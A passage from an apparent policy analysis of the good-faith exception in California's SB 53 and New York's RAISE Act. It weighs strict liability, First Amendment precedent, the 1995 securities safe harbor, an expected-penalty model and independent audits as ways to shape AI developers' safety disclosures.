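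But a developer can also test less and disclose less. The sentence "We did not test whether this model can help make chemical weapons" is true, so it doesn't breach the ban and doesn't need the exception. The developer would be liable only if its framework required the test, and it writes the framework itself. It also has a reason to avoid the test, because a bad result might require expensive safeguards.

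Repealing the exception wouldn't solve this problem, because neither law sets a minimum amount of testing. Officials and customers would learn more from a company's admission that it ran no test than from a confident but unsupported claim, because the admission would at least show them where to look.

### What a ban without an exception would do

Without the exception, a developer would break the law whenever a material claim about risk turned out to be false, no matter how good its evidence was. Lawyers call this strict liability. It would penalize carelessness and lies, but it would also discourage developers from making specific claims.

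Suppose a system card contains 20 judgments about what a model can't do, and each has a 95 percent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent. A careful developer would therefore have about a 64 percent chance of making at least one false statement. If it cut the card to two judgments, that chance would fall to just under 10 percent.

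Smaller developers could say nothing, but large developers have to publish summaries of their assessments and the results. They could still make those summaries very bland, with statements like "Our tests may not have detected every risk", which is true of every model and so gives readers no information about the one being assessed. Developers could also stop discussing catastrophic risk where no law requires it, such as in interviews, blog posts and research papers.

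In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic warned that without the law, competition could push AI companies to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs. A rule that punished honest mistakes would add to the pressure to disclose less.

The exception is most clearly needed for incident reports. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's critique of the act before its March amendment, described the 72-hour deadline as a "no-win situation" because a company might give the state inaccurate information if it reported early and miss the deadline if it waited for the facts. The firm complained that the act seemed to have no safe harbor for a preliminary report that the company later corrected.

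The amendment kept the deadline but addressed part of that complaint. A company that honestly reports on day two that its model reached ten computers, then learns on day nine that it reached 200, can now rely on the exception if its first count was reasonable. It may also file an amended report. The state would lose useful early warnings if companies had to be certain before they could safely describe an incident.

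### Would the First Amendment allow a stricter ban?

A ban on honest mistakes would also be harder to defend in court. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, rejected the idea that the First Amendment never protects false statements.

Justice Breyer's separate opinion, which Justice Kagan joined, matters more for AI. He was more willing to let governments punish false statements about easily checked facts than false statements about subjects such as history and the social sciences, where officials who decide what is true can frighten people out of saying valuable things. A claim about how many tests a company ran is like a statement of easily checked fact, while a judgment about whether AI will make biological attacks more likely is closer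 to a claim about history or social science.

Libel law offers a possible middle course. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states can make a publisher pay a private person for a false statement only if the publisher was at fault, though carelessness can be enough. The good-faith exception similarly protects a developer who was careful and honest, while a careless one can still break the law.

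*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) raises a different problem. California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar content. X, formerly Twitter, sued, and the federal appeals court that covers California held that the rules probably violated the First Amendment. They made companies express views on controversial subjects, and the court didn't consider the reports ordinary commercial speech. California later settled and agreed not to enforce the rules.

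An AI developer could argue that the state is forcing it to take a side in a scientific dispute and punishing it if it picks the wrong one. The exception addresses only the punishment, because the developer must still publish. The state could distinguish *X Corp.* because SB 53 requires summaries of assessments the developer has already made of its own product. That is easier to defend than requiring a company's opinion about extremism, although a developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable is less clearly factual than a test score.

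The Constitution probably doesn't require an exception for misleading sales claims, but it may require one for an executive's essay or a scientific judgment about a contested risk. A court that thought the ban went too far could strike it down for all statements of that kind, including lies. Under the New York act, the rest of the act would at least survive if a court invalidated one part.

### What happened when Congress protected forecasts

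In the early 1990s, companies complained that they had stopped making forecasts because shareholders sued them whenever one turned out to be wrong. Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which created a safe harbor from private lawsuits for many statements about the future.

A company can qualify in two main ways. It can label the statement as a forecast and add "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make it wrong, or it can qualify if the investor fails to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. This is more generous than the good-faith exception, because an honest forecast with almost no evidence behind it can qualify, and many courts have held that adequate warnings protect even a speaker who knew the forecast was false.

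In *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (2001), Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson tested whether the law led companies to say more. They compared the sales and earnings forecasts of 523 drug, computer hardware and software companies before the law and in the first year after it. More companies issued forecasts after the law passed, and the average number of forecasts rose.

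Other things also changed that year, and the market for technology shares was strong. The researchers therefore checked whether the increase was larger at companies that had faced a greater risk of lawsuits, and it was. This suggests that the safe harbor caused at least part of the increase, because those companies gained the most protection from it.

Nelson and Adam Pritchard later found, in *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), that companies at greater risk of being sued listed more risks, updated their warnings more often and used more readable language. The difference narrowed after the Securities and Exchange Commission made such warnings compulsory in 2005, as companies at lower risk of lawsuits improved theirs. A threat of liability can therefore make warnings more useful, as long as companies can reduce the threat by writing better ones.

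Other evidence is less encouraging. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2021), by Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu, found that judges and regulators were less likely to criticize warnings that were long and full of standard phrases. But some courts have been stricter. In *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004), a federal appeals court refused to dismiss a case against a medical company partly because its warnings had stayed the same while its risks may have changed.

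Developers could respond to the good-faith exception in the same way, by filling system cards with standard caveats. Courts can discourage this by giving credit only for caveats specific to the model. For example, "Four of our ten cyber tests failed to run" should help a developer show that its statement was reasonable, but "all evaluations have limitations" should not.

The 1995 law is an imperfect guide for several reasons:

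- Investors learn within months whether a sales forecast was right. Nobody may ever learn whether a model could have helped someone make a weapon.
- Companies often want to publish forecasts because investors ask for them. An AI developer gains much less from publishing bad news about its model.
- The safe harbor removed the threat of private lawsuits that could cost many millions of dollars. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no private lawsuits and much smaller penalties, so protection from them may encourage much less speech.

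The study therefore supports the general claim that fear of liability makes companies say less, but it doesn't show that this exception will lead AI developers to disclose more.

### How much deterrence does the exception remove?

A simple example helps to separate the effect of the $1 million cap from the effect of the exception.

Suppose a large developer wants to claim that its new model can't carry out a cyberattack on its own. It can test the model for two days or for two months before making the claim. Every probability below is an assumption:

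- After two days of testing, the claim has a 20 percent chance of being false. After two months, it has a 10 percent chance.
- If the claim is false, the attorney general has a 30 percent chance of finding out, suing and proving it.
- The exception saves the developer 90 percent of the time if it tested for two months. If it tested for two days, the exception saves it 25 percent of the time in strict courts and 80 percent of the time in lenient ones.
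- A developer that loses pays the full $1 million.

The expected penalty is the chance that the claim is false, multiplied by the chance that the attorney general proves it, the chance that the exception fails, and $1 million. With two days of testing and a strict court, that is 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.75 × $1 million, or $45,000.

| | Two days of testing | Two months of testing | Saving from longer testing |
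|---|---|---|---|
| No exception | $60,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Exception in strict courts | $45,000 | $3,000 | $42,000 |
| Exception in lenient courts | $12,000 | $3,000 | $9,000 |

The exception lowers the expected penalty in every case, but it doesn't always weaken the incentive to be careful, which depends on how much a developer saves by testing longer. In strict courts, the saving rises from $30,000 to $42,000, because good testing now gives the developer a defense as well as a better chance of being right. In lenient courts, it falls to $9,000, because careless developers get the defense too. With these numbers, the exception strengthens the incentive as long as courts excuse fewer than 45 percent of the developers that tested for two days.

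All three savings are tiny. Two months of expert testing would probably cost far more than $42,000, even before counting losses from a later launch. A developer that cared only about this penalty would test for two days whether or not the exception existed.

The reason is the cap on penalties. It is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue that makes a developer "large", or about 17 and a half hours of revenue for a company at that threshold. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, it is about 26 minutes of revenue. Stanford Law School also warns that the penalty may be trivial for such companies, and that one attorney general's office has to weigh AI cases against many other priorities. If so, even 30 percent may be too high an estimate of the chance of a successful case.

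If the cap were $10 million, every figure in the table would be ten times as large, and longer testing would save the developer $420,000 in strict courts. Cutting a $10 million penalty to $1 million removes 90 percent of the expected penalty. For the exception to remove as much, it would have to protect developers in nine out of ten cases they would otherwise lose. The cap also reduces the penalty for deliberate lies, which the exception doesn't protect.

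The comparison is rough. Legislators considered a $10 million maximum only for the worst repeat offenders, so the final bill didn't cut every penalty by 90 percent. A court might also count several false statements as several violations. Developers have other reasons to be careful, including their reputations and other deception laws. But if legislators wanted to deter false statements more strongly, raising the cap would do more than repealing the exception, and it wouldn't punish honest mistakes.

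The European Union's AI Act requires fault, which gives a careful and honest company a defense there too, but its maximum fine is much higher than California's or New York's. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models that "intentionally or negligently" breaks its duties or gives the Commission misleading information. The maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million.

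### Other ways to write the rule

Legislators could return to a knowledge standard like the one in New York's 2025 bill. That standard would be the easiest to defend under the First Amendment, and developers could speak without fearing liability for honest mistakes. But it would give them a reason to avoid learning whether their statements are true, and the attorney general would have to prove knowledge even when a company had obviously been careless.

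Another approach would keep the exception and require developers to describe their uncertainty. A law could require each system card to state which version of the model the company tested, how many tests failed to run, how wide the margin of error was, and whether any qualified reviewer disagreed. An investigator could check most of these facts against the company's records, and a developer would find it harder to defend an error about them than an error of judgment. The requirement could still produce boilerplate, and developers might challenge it under *X Corp.*, though a requirement to disclose facts about tests is easier to defend than a requirement to disclose opinions.

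Independent audits would address the problem that the developer holds the evidence. Illinois has adopted this approach in its audit law, SB 315. An auditor can compare a company's claims with its records before anyone suspects a violation, which California's attorney general normally can't do. Audits could also help honest developers, because a claim is easier to defend as reasonable if an outsider has checked it. An audit's value depends on what the auditor may see and whether anyone outside the company learns of a bad result. An auditor may also be able to confirm that a company ran its tests but not judge whether they were the right tests.

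California dropped the audit requirement from SB 53, but in September 2026 it passed two laws that could make voluntary audits more useful. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 gives the state until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework" for outside assessments.

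GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill's text is more modest. It doesn't require developers to hire an approved organization. A developer may pay for its own assessment, though the payment can't depend on the result. Each organization must report to the state every year on its methods, funding and possible conflicts of interest, but not on what it found at each company, so a bad assessment could stay private.

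Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met a state-identified standard is also "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This clause may not apply to a penalty case under SB 53, which is about a false statement and doesn't have to allege harm. A court could still treat a good audit as evidence that the developer's claim was reasonable. Once approved organizations were available, the attorney general could also ask why a developer made a confident claim without an audit. However, SB 813 doesn't make anyone liable just for failing to follow its standards.

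New York's new office could use its rulemaking power to make the exception more precise without a new statute, and it may also consider requiring developers to publish more safety information. For example, a rule could treat a claim about a model's abilities as normally unreasonable unless the developer kept its test results and disclosed any important difference between the tested and released models. Developers would then know what to record, and courts would have a starting point that the statute lacks.

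The office couldn't use such a rule to remove the exception or the requirement of good faith, and a developer could argue that a very strict rule contradicts the statute's reference to "the circumstances". The rule would also go out of date as testing improved, and it wouldn't bind California's courts. But developers usually publish one system card for the whole country, so a New York rule could also change what Californians read. If rules aren't enough, the office can recommend changes to the act in the annual report it must publish from January 2028, according to the New York State Legislature.
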